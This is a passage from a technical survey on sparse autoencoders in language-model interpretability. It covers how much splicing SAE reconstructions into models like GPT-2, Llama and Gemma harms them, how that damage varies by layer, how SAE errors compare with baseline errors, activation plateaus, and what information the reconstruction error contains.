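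For an SAE at layer 30 of Llama-3-8B, with N = 10,000, the four terms are 6.206, 0.915, 0.049 and 0.748 bits, and the bound is about 7.92 bits. When the calibration text was only an eighth as long, a quarter of the new texts needed a feature missing from the pool, and the bound rose to 12.05 bits.

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal call a bound "non-vacuous" if it is lower than the loss of a model that gives every token the same probability. They also compute a stricter bound, which must hold at once for every possible pool of the same size, and report the first sample size at which that bound is non-vacuous. All losses below are in bits.

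| Model and SAE layer | Original loss | Spliced loss | Bound | Stricter bound | Uniform guess | Texts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, 6 | 7.19 | 7.39 | 9.18 | 13.96 | 15.62 | 2,000 |
| Gemma-2B, 12 | 5.94 | 6.41 | 8.34 | 16.91 | 17.97 | 3,008 |
| Llama-3-8B, 30 | 5.30 | 6.21 | 8.24 | 16.46 | 16.97 | 5,008 |

All three pass, but the standard is very low. The bound isn't needed for the original model's loss, which can be measured directly. The same 5,008 texts give a direct bound of 5.59 bits for Llama-3-8B. The looser bound is meant to show how much the SAE preserves. With unlimited text and a complete pool, it is roughly the original loss plus twice the rise caused by splicing. For Llama-3-8B it would stay non-vacuous until that rise reached about 5.8 bits, enough to divide the average probability of the true token by more than 50. A pass therefore rules out a severely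 damaged model but doesn't show that the SAE has kept most of what the model can do, so the reconstruction loss gap is more informative.

### Early layers or late layers?

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal repeated the test at eight of Llama-3-8B's 32 layers. They also tested the spliced models on three multiple-choice benchmarks: WinoGrande, where the model picks which of two nouns fits a sentence; PIQA, which tests physical common sense; and HellaSwag, mentioned above. Guessing scores 50% on WinoGrande and PIQA and 25% on HellaSwag.

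| Layer | Loss (bits) | Same top token as original | Texts needed for stricter bound | WinoGrande | PIQA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No SAE | 5.29 | 100% | – | 70.5% | 80.4% | 63.4% |
| 4 | 15.72 | 0.8% | never passes | 50.3% | 48.7% | 27.3% |
| 8 | 15.15 | 0.0% | never passes | 50.9% | 48.6% | 25.2% |
| 12 | 12.13 | 14.7% | never passes | 52.6% | 50.2% | 30.6% |
| 16 | 10.72 | 18.1% | never passes | 56.1% | 59.7% | 40.3% |
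| 20 | 8.73 | 36.2% | 450,000 | 56.0% | 63.5% | 44.1% |
| 24 | 7.90 | 46.6% | 150,000 | 64.6% | 73.6% | 54.1% |
| 28 | 7.84 | 49.6% | 90,000 | 59.2% | 76.2% | 56.2% |
| 30 | 6.21 | 67.0% | 10,000 | 61.9% | 76.2% | 58.2% |

An SAE at layer 4 or 8 reduces the model to chance performance, while one at layer 30 preserves much of its ability. The SAE at layer 20 meets the stricter bound even though the two models agree on the most likely token only 36% of the time, so the bound is a weak guarantee. At layer 30, the damage varies by task, with the model losing about 14% of its advantage over guessing on PIQA and HellaSwag but 42% on WinoGrande.

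In one example, the prompt is a short syllogism about a violinist who, like every musician, is never completely silent on stage. The original model correctly continues with "silent". Inserting an SAE at layer 12 makes an exclamation mark the most likely next token, while inserting one at layer 24 keeps "silent" as the most likely, with a KL divergence of only 0.01.

This looks like the opposite of the LAMBADA result, where SAEs at late layers did the most damage. Both results can hold because the damage depends on the size of the reconstruction error and on how much later layers amplify it. For a small error e at some layer, the model's output changes by about Je, where the matrix J describes how the remaining layers respond to small changes. An early SAE's error passes through more layers, so it has more chances to grow, but a late SAE can still do more harm if its reconstruction is bad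 enough.

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal separated the initial reconstruction error from its amplification by later layers in Llama-3-8B. They ran both the original activation and its reconstruction through a few more layers, and measured the KL divergence between the resulting distributions after each added layer. At layers 4 and 8, the divergence was clear from the start and grew severely within one or two layers. At layers 12 to 20, it started smaller and built up over more layers. At layers 24 to 30, it started low and hardly grew. The late SAEs therefore reconstruct activations better, and the layers after them amplify the error less.

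In GPT-2 small, reconstructions probably get worse in later layers. Anders and Bloom suggest that later layers contain more features, and since every SAE in the set has the same number, the later ones miss more. The order of the layers also reversed on longer texts with the same model and SAEs, so depth alone can't explain which layers suffer most.

The conflict is smaller than it looks. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal tested SAEs from the same GPT-2 small set at six layers, and the basic bound barely differed between them. This is expected, because the best and worst SAEs in the set differ by only about 0.25 nats (0.36 bits) of loss on ordinary text. In Llama-3-8B, the best and worst layers differ by 9.5 bits.

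The size of the Llama effect, though, is probably poor evidence about Llama itself. At layer 16, splicing raised the loss by 5.4 bits, or about 3.8 nats. Delisle and Tan inserted their own SAE at the middle of the closely related Llama-3.1-8B and found a rise of 0.089 nats, about forty times less. The two studies used different texts, but a more likely cause of the gap is that Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal kept only 64 features per token in SAEs designed to use 192. The number of features made a large difference in their own results at layer 30, where the stricter bound needed about 1,000 texts to pass with 128 features and about 774,000 with 16. Keeping fewer features may simply do more damage at the early layers.

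In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs for every layer of Qwen3-1.7B and found a third pattern. The model kept most of its performance with an SAE at either of the first two layers. Performance was markedly worse at layers 2 to 4, then improved gradually towards the end of the network. The researchers suggest that the early layers hold simple local features and that layers 2 to 4 mix them in ways that are harder to copy, but they didn't test this. The fraction of variance explained barely reflected the drop, because it stayed high at nearly every layer. Allowing more active features also hardly changed this fraction, although it generally improved the model's predictions.

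## Does SAE error do more harm than other errors of the same size?

The fraction of variance explained was a poor guide to the damage in Qwen3-1.7B, possibly because the errors at some layers pointed in more harmful directions. Researchers have tested whether SAE errors point in unusually harmful directions by comparing them with artificial errors of the same length. In GPT-2 small, SAE errors do much more harm than purely random ones, but they seem to do about as much harm as errors that resemble the natural variation in the model's activations.

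### How the harm depends on direction

For a small error e, the earlier approximations for the change in the model's output scores (d ≈ Je) and for the resulting KL divergence (½ dᵀHd) combine to give

KL divergence ≈ ½ eᵀFe, where F = JᵀHJ

*FishBack* (2026), a paper on steering, derives the same formula for deliberate changes to an activation. The matrix F measures how sensitive the model's predictions are to a change in each direction. F depends on the activation, so it differs from token to token.

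The formula has no term proportional to e because, as *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) points out, KL divergence is at its minimum, zero, when there is no error, so its slope there is zero. Doubling a small error therefore quadruples the divergence. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) interprets the formula as half the variance of the changes in the output scores, with each token weighted by its original probability. An error that raises every token's score by the same amount does no harm, because only differences between scores affect the probabilities.

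Suppose an activation has two entries and F has 10 and 0.1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. An error of length 1 along the first axis gives a divergence of ½ × 10 = 5, and an error of the same length along the second axis gives 0.05. An error of length 1 in a random direction has, on average, half its squared length on each axis, so its divergence averages about 2.5.

In a large space, a random error usually does much less harm than an error of the same length along the most sensitive axes, because it is spread across every axis. GPT-2 small's activations have 768 entries, so each axis gets on average only 1/768 of a random error's squared length. If the sensitivity were 10 along 20 of the axes and zero along the rest, a random error of length 1 would give an average divergence of about 0.13. An error of the same length confined to the 20 sensitive axes would give 5, about 38 times as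 much.

### Comparing reconstructions with random points

An experiment from March 2024 compared SAE errors with random errors of the same size in GPT-2 small, using the twelve public residual-stream SAEs discussed earlier. For every activation x, the experimenter measured the distance to its reconstruction x̂ and drew a random point at the same distance from x. The experimenter then ran the model twice on the same 16,000 sequences of 128 tokens (about 2 million tokens), once with the reconstructions in place of the activations and once with the random points.

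The reconstructions gave a KL divergence 2.2 to 4.5 times as high as the random points, depending on the layer, and raised the loss two to four times as much. For small errors, divergence grows with the square of the error's length, so an SAE error did about as much harm as a random error 1.5 to 2.1 times as long. The whole distribution of divergences was higher for the reconstructions, so the result wasn't caused by a few tokens with very high divergence.

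The reconstructions also tended to be shorter than the original activations, so the experimenter tested whether the lost length was the cause. Shortening x to the length of x̂ without changing its direction had almost no effect on the predictions, and stretching x̂ back to the length of x made the predictions slightly worse. This makes sense, because each layer of GPT-2 normalises the residual stream before using it.

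The test rules out uniform shrinkage but not the uneven shrinkage that a sparsity penalty tends to cause. If the penalty lowers the strength of every active feature by 0.5, strengths of 4 and 1 become 3.5 and 0.5. The weaker feature loses half its strength and the stronger one loses an eighth, so the direction of the activation changes as well as its length.

Another possible explanation was that SAE errors build up across the text. Random errors at different tokens are independent, but an SAE may make similar errors at many tokens, which attention heads could then add up. To test this, the experimenter replaced the activation only at token 32 and measured the divergence over the next 16 tokens. The divergences were smaller overall, but the reconstruction still caused more than twice as much divergence as the random point at tokens 32 and 33, except at token 33 for layer 11.

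The gap was smaller for SAEs trained on attention head outputs, where the reconstruction caused 0.9 to 1.7 times as much divergence as the random point. The change in length also accounted for more of the gap for these SAEs.

These averages hide large differences between tokens. For a few tokens, the experimenter compared the layer 6 reconstruction with 500 random points at the same distance from the original activation. Many reconstructions did about as much harm as a typical random point, while others did far more. A token with a large gap between the two kinds of error at one layer often had a large gap at other layers too, so some tokens seem to be hard for SAEs in general. Token frequency had almost no correlation with the gap. The tokens with the largest average gaps did look rare, but probably because a rare token's average comes from few examples and is therefore more likely to be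 extreme in either direction.

### Why random errors might do less harm

The simplest explanation is that a language model doesn't use all directions equally. If GPT-2 used only half of its 768 dimensions, half of a random error's squared length would fall in the unused dimensions and have no effect, while an SAE trained on real activations would make most of its errors in the dimensions the model uses. The SAE's divergence would then be about twice as high. The largest gap, a factor of 4.5, would require GPT-2 to use only about 170 dimensions. The explanation also works if the model uses every dimension but is much more sensitive to some than to others.

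A second explanation is that SAEs leave out whole features. A random error changes every feature a little, whereas an SAE that can use only a few features per token may reconstruct some well and lose others completely. For example, GPT-2's representation of a token's position in the text spans about 20 dimensions, so reconstructing the position alone accurately would take about 20 active features. Some of the SAEs in this test used as few as 12 per token on average. Related features that are active together cause the same difficulty. A text about Central Park may also activate features for New York City, the state of New York and the United States, and the sparsity penalty favours dropping some of them. A linear map can predict part of the SAE's error from the activation, which also suggests that the error isn't just noise.

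The third explanation is more favourable to SAEs. In a model that uses superposition, every active feature produces faint false signals for features with overlapping directions. Later layers would need a way to filter these out, such as a threshold below which they treat a signal as zero. Such filtering would also remove most random noise. A random error of length 10 in 768 dimensions changes the signal along any one direction by only about 10/√768, or 0.36. But if the SAE leaves out one feature with a strength of 10, the whole error lies along that feature's direction. With a threshold of 1, later layers would filter out most of the random error but would still be affected by the missing feature. An SAE that found the model's true features but got their strengths wrong could therefore do more harm than random noise of the same length.

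An early test by Jack Lindsey, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), fits this idea. Lindsey trained an SAE on a four-layer transformer and either set an active feature to zero or doubled its strength. The model responded considerably more to these changes than to random ones of the same size. But Lindsey noted that random directions are a weak baseline, because SAE features probably lie in the more important dimensions. The result could therefore arise because the model is more sensitive to some dimensions than others, even if it does no error correction.

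Error correction is at best part of the explanation. If it were the full explanation, almost every reconstruction should have done more harm than almost every random point at the same distance, but many did only average harm.

### A more realistic baseline

To separate these explanations, researchers need artificial errors that point in the directions in which activations really vary. Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel tried this in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (2024), by Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel. They found that GPT-2 small was much less sensitive to completely random directions than to directions based on the mean and covariance of real activations. (The covariance records how much the activations vary in each direction and how their entries vary together.)

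But their method had a flaw. They drew a new point y and moved the original activation x towards it. Moving a fraction α of the way gives

x + α(y − x) = (1 − α)x + αy

A 30% step adds 30% of y but also removes 30% of x. If the predictions change, that could be because x was partly removed, rather than because of the direction of y.

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, corrected this by using the difference between two unrelated activations:

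1. They measured the mean and covariance of real activations at a layer.
2. They drew two random vectors, y₁ and y₂, from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance.
3. They scaled y₁ − y₂ to the length they wanted to test and added it to x.

They called this direction a "cov-random mixture". For a second baseline, the "real mixture", they took y₁ and y₂ from the model's activations on other text. If every activation is a constant vector plus a sum of features, the subtraction removes the constant and leaves

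y₁ − y₂ ≈ Σᵢ [fᵢ(y₁) − fᵢ(y₂)] dᵢ

This is a combination of feature directions, so it is closer than random noise to what an SAE might get wrong. But about half of the features appear with negative strengths, which may have no meaning in the model.

Lee and Heimersheim first checked how much the old method had distorted the results. At layer 6, moving x towards another point changed the predictions more than adding a mixture of the same length, whether the points were real activations or random ones. With the old method, real activations had also seemed to give more sensitive directions than random points with the same covariance, but this difference almost disappeared with mixtures. Heimersheim and Mendel's post now has a note expressing less confidence in its original result on sensitive directions.

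Lee and Heimersheim then repeated the comparison between SAE reconstructions and artificial errors of the same length. They confirmed that reconstructions did much more harm than completely random points, but the two mixtures generally did about as much harm as the reconstructions. At layer 6 the match was close for SAEs with a range of L0 values and from more than one research group.

The match was worse at some other layers, and nobody has established why. In an earlier post on the same experiments, Daniel Lee (2024) suggests that the cause may be the baseline, the SAEs or something peculiar to certain layers of GPT-2. All of these comparisons use averages over about 2 million tokens. Two kinds of error can do the same average harm even if one affects every token moderately and the other affects a few severely, so the match doesn't explain the large variation between tokens.

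### What the two comparisons show

The comparison with random points shows that squared distance is a poor measure of harm. Someone who knows only how far a reconstruction is from the original, and assumes the error behaves like random noise, will underestimate the damage by a factor of two to four. The mixtures suggest that most of this gap comes from how activations are distributed. An SAE's errors tend to lie in directions where activations vary, and the model is more sensitive to changes in those directions.

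In the two-entry example, suppose nine tenths of the variance in the activations lies along the first axis, where the sensitivity is 10. Errors with an average squared length of 1 that vary in the same proportions give an average divergence of ½(0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0.1), or about 4.5. Completely random errors of the same size give about 2.5. An SAE with a divergence of 4.5 would therefore look unusually harmful compared with the random errors, but not compared with the errors that vary like the activations.

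SAE errors still harm the model, even if they are no worse than other realistic errors of the same size. Splicing in an SAE raises the loss by the same amount whichever baseline a researcher chooses, and a mixture of the same length would damage the model about as badly. The finding that SAE errors are ordinary matters more for improving SAEs. There might have been a specific fault to fix if the errors had been unusually harmful. Shortening ordinary errors should help about as much as shortening any other realistic error, and moving them into directions that the model ignores could help even more.

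A baseline is also uninformative if it resembles the SAE's errors too closely. For small errors that average zero, the average divergence depends only on F and the covariance of the errors. Artificial errors with the same covariance as the SAE's would therefore be almost guaranteed to do the same average harm, at least if F were similar for every token. Lee and Heimersheim matched the covariance of the activations instead, so the close match at layer 6 is a real finding about where the SAEs make their errors.

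They also found that SAEs differ in the direction of their errors. When they scaled the errors of different SAEs to the same length, the errors from sparser SAEs (those with a lower L0) did more harm. Sparser SAEs also usually have longer errors before scaling, so they tend to be worse in both respects. By contrast, errors from SAEs trained end to end on the model's output did little harm up to a length of about 50, after which the harm rose steeply. For comparison, two real activations at layer 6 are about 82 apart on average.

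### Activation plateaus

The formula with F describes only very small errors. *GIF* (2026), which uses the same formula to study how information flows through a model, notes that the formula doesn't show how inaccurate the approximation is for a change of a given size. The true divergence can be larger or smaller than the formula predicts.

One reason is that real activations seem to sit on plateaus, where moderate changes have little effect. Heimersheim and Mendel rotated activations near the start of GPT-2 small towards random points while keeping their length constant. The divergence barely changed until the angle reached about 40 degrees, at which point the activation has moved by 0.68 times its length. They found no plateau when they started from a random vector with a realistic mean and covariance instead of a real activation.

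Most SAE errors are shorter than that. In Mendoza-Smith's tests, they were between 0.33 and 0.59 times the length of the activation. If they behaved like those random rotations, many reconstructions would stay on the plateau and do almost no harm. The comparison is loose, because Heimersheim and Mendel changed the activation only at the last token of a ten-token text, at an early layer, while splicing changes it at every token. But it suggests that length alone can't explain the damage.

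Some of the flatness comes from the way researchers measure it. KL divergence grows with the square of a small change, so its curve always starts flat, even in a model with no error correction. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, found a step-like curve even when they changed the activations right at the end of the model, where no layers remain to correct the change. They therefore preferred to measure how far the final-layer activations moved. This distance rose steadily at first and then jumped, so the plateau sloped slightly but still ended abruptly.

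Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Plateaus: Where and How They Emerge*, traced the effect to the MLPs in GPT-2 Large. They took two texts that differed only in the last token and gradually changed the activation from the first text's to the second's. For some pairs, the output stayed close to the first text's output, changed suddenly partway through, and then stayed close to the second's. Each further layer made these plateaus flatter and the change between them sharper. The plateaus disappeared when they held the MLP outputs fixed, but holding the attention outputs fixed made little difference.

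The small-error formula can fail badly at such an edge. Suppose changes smaller than 1 along some direction don't affect a later layer's output. The sensitivity in that direction, measured at the original activation, is zero, so the formula predicts that an error in that direction does no harm, whatever its length. This is right for an error of 0.5 but could be completely wrong for an error of 1.5. Such edges could also explain why reconstructions at similar distances from the original activation do such different amounts of harm, since one may stay on the plateau while another just crosses the edge. The additional layers after an early SAE may reduce the harm in the first case and increase it in the second.

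The formula also predicts that an error and its opposite do equal harm. Lindsey's experiment suggests otherwise, because setting a feature to zero raised the loss much more than doubling it, although both changes have the same length. (For a model whose probabilities are accurate, the average rise in loss equals the KL divergence.) This matters for SAEs because they often weaken or omit features that are present. The mixtures add and remove features about equally, so they don't reproduce this bias toward removal.

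### Do reconstructions still look like real activations?

A reconstruction could be close to the original activation but so unlike the model's usual activations that the later layers can't process it properly. Researchers can test for this by checking whether the reconstruction has a plateau around it, meaning a region where small changes to the activation barely affect the model's output. Real activations have plateaus, while most random vectors don't.

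Giglemiani and colleagues built artificial activations out of SAE features near the start of GPT-2 small. In one version, they replaced each active feature with another that was active about equally often, and kept the original strengths. In a more careful version, they also chose features whose angles to the strongest feature were similar to those in the original activation. They then moved real activations towards these targets and recorded the distance at which the model's output changed fastest.

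| Target | Average distance of the fastest change |
|---|---|
| Real activation | 20.6 |
| Artificial activation, frequency and angles matched | 21.7 |
| Artificial activation, frequency matched | 24.8 |
| Random point with realistic mean and covariance | 26.2 |

The careful version of the artificial activations came close to real activations on this test. But when Giglemiani and colleagues moved away from the artificial activations instead, the plateaus were clearly weaker than those around real ones, and even the careful version did no better than random points. A real activation is therefore more than an arbitrary collection of features with plausible strengths.

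Reconstructions of real activations did much better. Giglemiani and colleagues found plateaus around these too, and moving towards a reconstruction had nearly the same effect as moving towards the original activation. The model responded slightly less to the reconstruction, which they took as a sign that some information had been lost. So at that layer of GPT-2 small, the rest of the model mostly responds to an SAE's output as it would to a real activation, and the harm probably comes from missing or altered content. They tested only the last token of ten-token texts, so the result may not hold when reconstructions replace every activation in a long text.

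### Evidence from larger models

The comparisons between reconstructions and artificial errors described so far all use GPT-2 small, which is very small by current standards. The evidence from larger models is less direct because it concerns feature directions and plateaus, not SAE errors.

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, found plateaus, or regions of stable output, in models of up to 7 billion parameters. The boundaries between these regions were sharper in larger models and after more training. If that trend continues, the small-error formula may be less reliable for large models than for GPT-2 small.

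Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested whether a model responds differently to changes along feature directions. They rotated an early activation towards one direction, towards another, and towards mixtures of the two, and measured how far they could rotate it before later activations changed by a set amount. They summarised the results with an exponent, p. If p is 2, the model responds no differently to the two original directions than to their mixtures. If p is above 2, a change spread over both directions must be larger than a change along one to have the same effect, as the error-correction explanation predicts.

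In Gemma-2-9B, the average exponent was 2.28 for the directions of frequently active SAE features, 2.03 for random directions, and 2.05 for averaged differences between unrelated activations, which resemble Lee and Heimersheim's real mixtures. It was 2.42 for directions built from pairs of contrasting prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". Exponents for such directions were also above 2 in five other models.

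Changes along single features affect the model more than mixtures of the same size, but the difference is fairly small. With an exponent of 2.28, a change split evenly between two equally sensitive features has to be only about 4% larger than a change along one of them to have the same effect. If the same rule held for a change spread evenly over 100 features, it would have to be about a third larger. The true difference may be greater, because SAE directions only approximate whatever features the model uses. In a toy model with known features, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found exponents of 3 to 3.4 for the true directions and only 2.3 to 2.6 for moderately misaligned ones.

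Plateaus may also have causes other than error correction between overlapping features. A commenter on Heimersheim and Mendel's post argued that a model that represents features as directions and behaves correctly would produce similar results even without superposition. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim accept that real activations may lie on a curved surface with fewer dimensions than the full space, and that the model may push small deviations back towards it.

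This possibility raises a problem for baselines that match only the mean and covariance. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, compared real activations with random vectors matched in this way in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B. Real activations usually grew longer as they passed through the layers, while the random vectors often shrank. At the best layer of each model, change in length alone distinguished the real activation from the random vector in at least 96% of pairs. The random vectors gradually came to behave more like real activations in later layers, which suggests that the models partly correct them.

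Lee and Heimersheim used such vectors only to choose a direction, and always started from a real activation, so this doesn't refute their result. In GPT-2 small, differences between real activations also gave almost the same result as differences between random vectors. But adding either kind of difference to x can produce an activation that no text would. So a mixture and an SAE error could do similar harm for different reasons.

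The baseline would need more changes in models where a few very large values dominate the variance. In Qwen-2.5-7B, for example, Delisle and Tan's figures imply that more than 99.8% of the variance lies along one direction. Random vectors with the same covariance would differ almost entirely along that direction, so their error would be quite unlike the SAE's, which has to lose most of its information in other directions. Repeating Lee and Heimersheim's test on such a model would probably require removing the dominant direction first or leaving out the tokens with the very large values.

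## What information is in the error?

In GPT-2 small, SAE errors tend to point in the directions in which activations vary. This helps explain how much harm the errors do, but not what information the reconstruction has lost. The lost information might be noise that the model ignores, or features that a larger SAE would learn. It might also be structure that no small set of features can represent, in which case making SAEs larger would never remove it from the error.

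The error e is completely determined by the activation x, because an SAE always gives the same reconstruction for the same activation. A complicated enough function of x could therefore predict e exactly. Engels and colleagues tested how much of e a very simple function can predict.

### Linear and nonlinear error

They used published SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and ran 300 texts of 1,024 tokens through the models. They left out the first 200 tokens of every text because SAEs reconstruct early tokens more easily. On 150,000 of the remaining activations they fitted the matrix B that best predicts the error from the activation, and they tested it on the other 97,000. B splits the error into two parts (leaving out a constant that they also fitted):

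linear error = Bx

nonlinear error = e − Bx

Depending on the SAE, B predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error.

Suppose the SAE has never learned a feature whose direction d has length 1 and is at right angles to everything else in the activation. The SAE then leaves out (d · x)d, which is a linear function of x, so B can predict this error perfectly. A feature that the SAE has learned but applies badly can cause mostly nonlinear error. For example, suppose the feature's strength is 0, 1 or 4, equally often, and the SAE treats strengths below 2 as 0. The error is then 0, 1 or 0 respectively, and the best straight line through those points accounts for only about 8% of the variance.

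B seems to do more than undo shrinkage. The Gemma reconstructions were about 10% shorter than the activations, but if B only corrected for that, the predicted error would point the same way as x. The cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.5 (an angle of about 60 degrees).

The squared length of the error was even easier to predict than the error itself. A single weighted sum of the activation's entries accounted for 70% to 95% of the variance in squared length. Token identity, the number of active features, the activation's length and the model's loss were much worse predictors, although token identity did better in the first few layers.

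This is what one would expect if the error consists largely of missing features. Suppose each missing feature is either off or on with a fixed strength sᵢ, and all the directions are at right angles. If wᵢ is the feature's current strength, then wᵢ² = sᵢwᵢ, because wᵢ is either 0 or sᵢ. So

‖e‖² = Σ wᵢ² = Σ sᵢwᵢ = (Σ sᵢdᵢ) · x

and a weighted sum of the entries of x gives the squared length exactly. Real features vary in strength and overlap, so the prediction is only approximate. When Engels and colleagues ran the same test on the two parts separately, the length of the linear error was clearly easier to predict than that of the nonlinear error.

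Linear error can still contain things other than missing features. Suppose that, along one direction, an activation is the sum of a signal with variance 3 and unrelated noise with variance 1, and that the SAE reproduces the signal perfectly. The error is then the noise. The activation contains the same noise, so a linear map from the activation can predict a quarter of the error's variance. If the noise lay along a direction with no signal, the map could predict all of it.

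Engels and colleagues model the error as the sum of features the SAE has not learned, dense content that no small set of directions can represent, and mistakes the SAE makes with the features it has learned. They suggest that linear error consists mostly of unlearned features and dense content, and that nonlinear error consists mostly of the SAE's mistakes.

They checked this on artificial data. They treated an SAE's reconstructions as activations, so that they knew every feature, and fed them back into the SAE. They hid some of the features from the SAE, added noise to its input to imitate dense content, and added noise to its output to imitate mistakes. Their estimates of the two kinds of noise correlated with the amounts added at 0.98 and 0.90. A similar check on sums of random directions didn't work, so the method seems to depend on the features being arranged realistically.

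### Larger SAEs fail on the same tokens

Adding features to an SAE reduces its linear error, but in the middle layers of Gemma 2 it hardly changes the nonlinear error if L0 stays the same. For example, if an SAE has an FVU of 0.25 and B predicts half of its error, the nonlinear error is 0.125 of the activation's variance. A larger SAE with an FVU of 0.20 has the same nonlinear error if B predicts only 37.5% of its error. At some other layers, the nonlinear error shrank a little as SAEs grew, though there were too few SAEs to be sure. The nonlinear error also fell when the SAEs could use more features per token.

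When Engels and colleagues extrapolated the curves to SAEs larger than any they had, the total error levelled off above the nonlinear error. Even a very large SAE would then have some linear error, which fits the idea that activations have a dense part. This conclusion depends on nonlinear error staying flat at sizes they couldn't test.

Small and large SAEs also reconstruct the same tokens badly. Multiplying a small SAE's squared error on each token by the same constant gave a good prediction of a larger SAE's error on that token. A larger SAE therefore seems to shrink all the errors by a similar proportion, without doing much to fix the worst ones. If an SAE reconstructs an important passage badly, switching to a larger SAE of the same kind probably won't solve the problem.

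Training on a narrower kind of text may help more. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) applied the same split to SAEs trained only on clinical text, again for Gemma 2 9B. These SAEs had smaller errors than general-purpose SAEs, and a linear map predicted less of the remaining error. On this text, the linear error of the general-purpose SAEs probably included medical features that they had no room for.

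Choosing features more carefully reduces the error only slightly. Engels and colleagues replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, a slower algorithm that searches for a good set of features for each activation, and kept the decoder directions and the number of active features the same. The total FVU fell by 3% to 5%, but the nonlinear part stayed almost constant. Gradient pursuit is a greedy search, so it can miss the best set. Still, if nonlinear error does consist of mistakes, most of them probably come from the decoder directions or the limit on active features.

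The amount of error is also a poor guide to how many features are missing. On synthetic data with known features, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* found that three of four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features. An SAE with the right features can have a larger error than one with the wrong ones. In a toy model with 50 known features, about 11 active at a time, an SAE limited to one active feature learned blends of features that often occur together. It reconstructed its inputs better than an SAE built by hand from the true features with the same limit. An SAE trained with a limit of 11 learned the true features. An SAE with correct features may therefore have some unavoidable error at low L0.

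### Does the model use both parts?

Engels and colleagues trained one new SAE on the linear part of the error and another on the nonlinear part to see what each contained. The errors came from an SAE with about 16,000 features at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, where the two parts are about equal in size. The SAE trained on linear error left about 54% of the variance unexplained, and the one trained on nonlinear error left about 59%. A language model then wrote a description of each of 1,000 features from both new SAEs and used it to predict where the feature would be active. Its predictions were about five percentage points better for the features from linear error.

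Both differences suggest that linear error contains more unlearned features, but the differences are small. Both new SAEs left more than half of the variance unexplained, so even linear error contains more than features a second SAE can find.

Engels and colleagues next tested how much each part of the error affects the model's loss. They inserted x̂ plus the linear error in one run and x̂ plus the nonlinear error in another, and compared the loss with that of inserting x̂ alone. Each part restored the loss roughly in proportion to its size, though the linear part may have restored slightly more than its share. If either part had been noise with no effect on the model's output, adding it back would not have changed the loss.

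The small-error formula from the previous section, ½ eᵀFe, helps to interpret this. B's predictions are uncorrelated with the leftover errors, so the average harms from the two should roughly add up if the model's sensitivity is similar from token to token. Restoring each part helps in proportion to its size, which under that assumption suggests that neither lies in directions where the model is unusually sensitive. Being harder to interpret therefore doesn't make the nonlinear error harmless.

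But part of the error can affect the model's output without containing anything the model computed. Suppose an SAE wrongly activates a feature for French text on an English sentence. Its reconstruction then contains a French signal that the activation lacks, and the error contains the same signal with a minus sign. Adding the error back lowers the loss because it cancels the false signal. If nonlinear error comes mostly from the SAE's mistakes, much of it may be corrections like this, which contain no lost information.

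Some of the error is also predictable from SAEs elsewhere in the model. Engels and colleagues used SAE reconstructions of the three terms that add up to the layer 20 residual stream: the previous residual stream, the output of an attention block and the output of an MLP. Each reconstruction predicted 6% to 10% of the layer 20 SAE's error and 4% to 14% of the nonlinear part of that error. The earlier SAEs therefore captured some information that the layer 20 SAE missed, though most of the error remained unexplained.

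### Dense content and a separate path for it

SAEs are designed on the assumption that each feature is usually off. Some quantities, such as a token's distance from the start of the paragraph, don't fit this assumption because they have a value at every token. An SAE can represent such a quantity only with features that are active very often.

In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied dense features, which they define as those active on more than 10% of tokens. To test whether training creates these features by accident, they removed the subspace spanned by an SAE's dense features from the layer 25 activations of Gemma 2 2B. A new SAE trained on what remained learned far fewer dense features. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary features, the new SAE still learned many dense ones. The density therefore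 seems to come from the activations themselves.

Many dense features form pairs that point in opposite directions. A feature's strength can't be negative, so an SAE needs two features to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. Sun and colleagues found dense features that track the token's position, the model's uncertainty about the next token, or the next token's first letter. The meaning of others seems to depend on the text. One pair at layer 12 appeared to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one passage, and healthcare from a press conference in another. No fixed label would describe that pair, even if the SAE reconstructed it perfectly.

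Engels and colleagues had suggested giving dense content a separate route around the sparse features. In 2026, Deng, Jin and colleagues, in *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not*, tested this idea at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. They placed a small linear path beside the SAE, so that the reconstruction is the sum of the two outputs:

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ + UVx

The matrix V reduces the activation from 2,304 dimensions to 24 numbers, and U turns those numbers back into a vector of the original size. This path has no sparsity limit. With it, the SAEs learned up to 84% fewer dense features. Probes that used only a few sparse features also worked better than with ordinary SAEs of the same sparsity.

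Deng and colleagues then measured how much the model depends on the content of the dense path. Removing this content from the activations multiplied the model's loss by 7.5. Removing the 24 directions of greatest variance, which span nearly the same space, multiplied it by only 2.8. Removing the path's content also reduced the accuracy of classifying exam questions by topic from 98.7% to chance, while switching off the 2,048 sparse features most closely related to topic left it almost unchanged.

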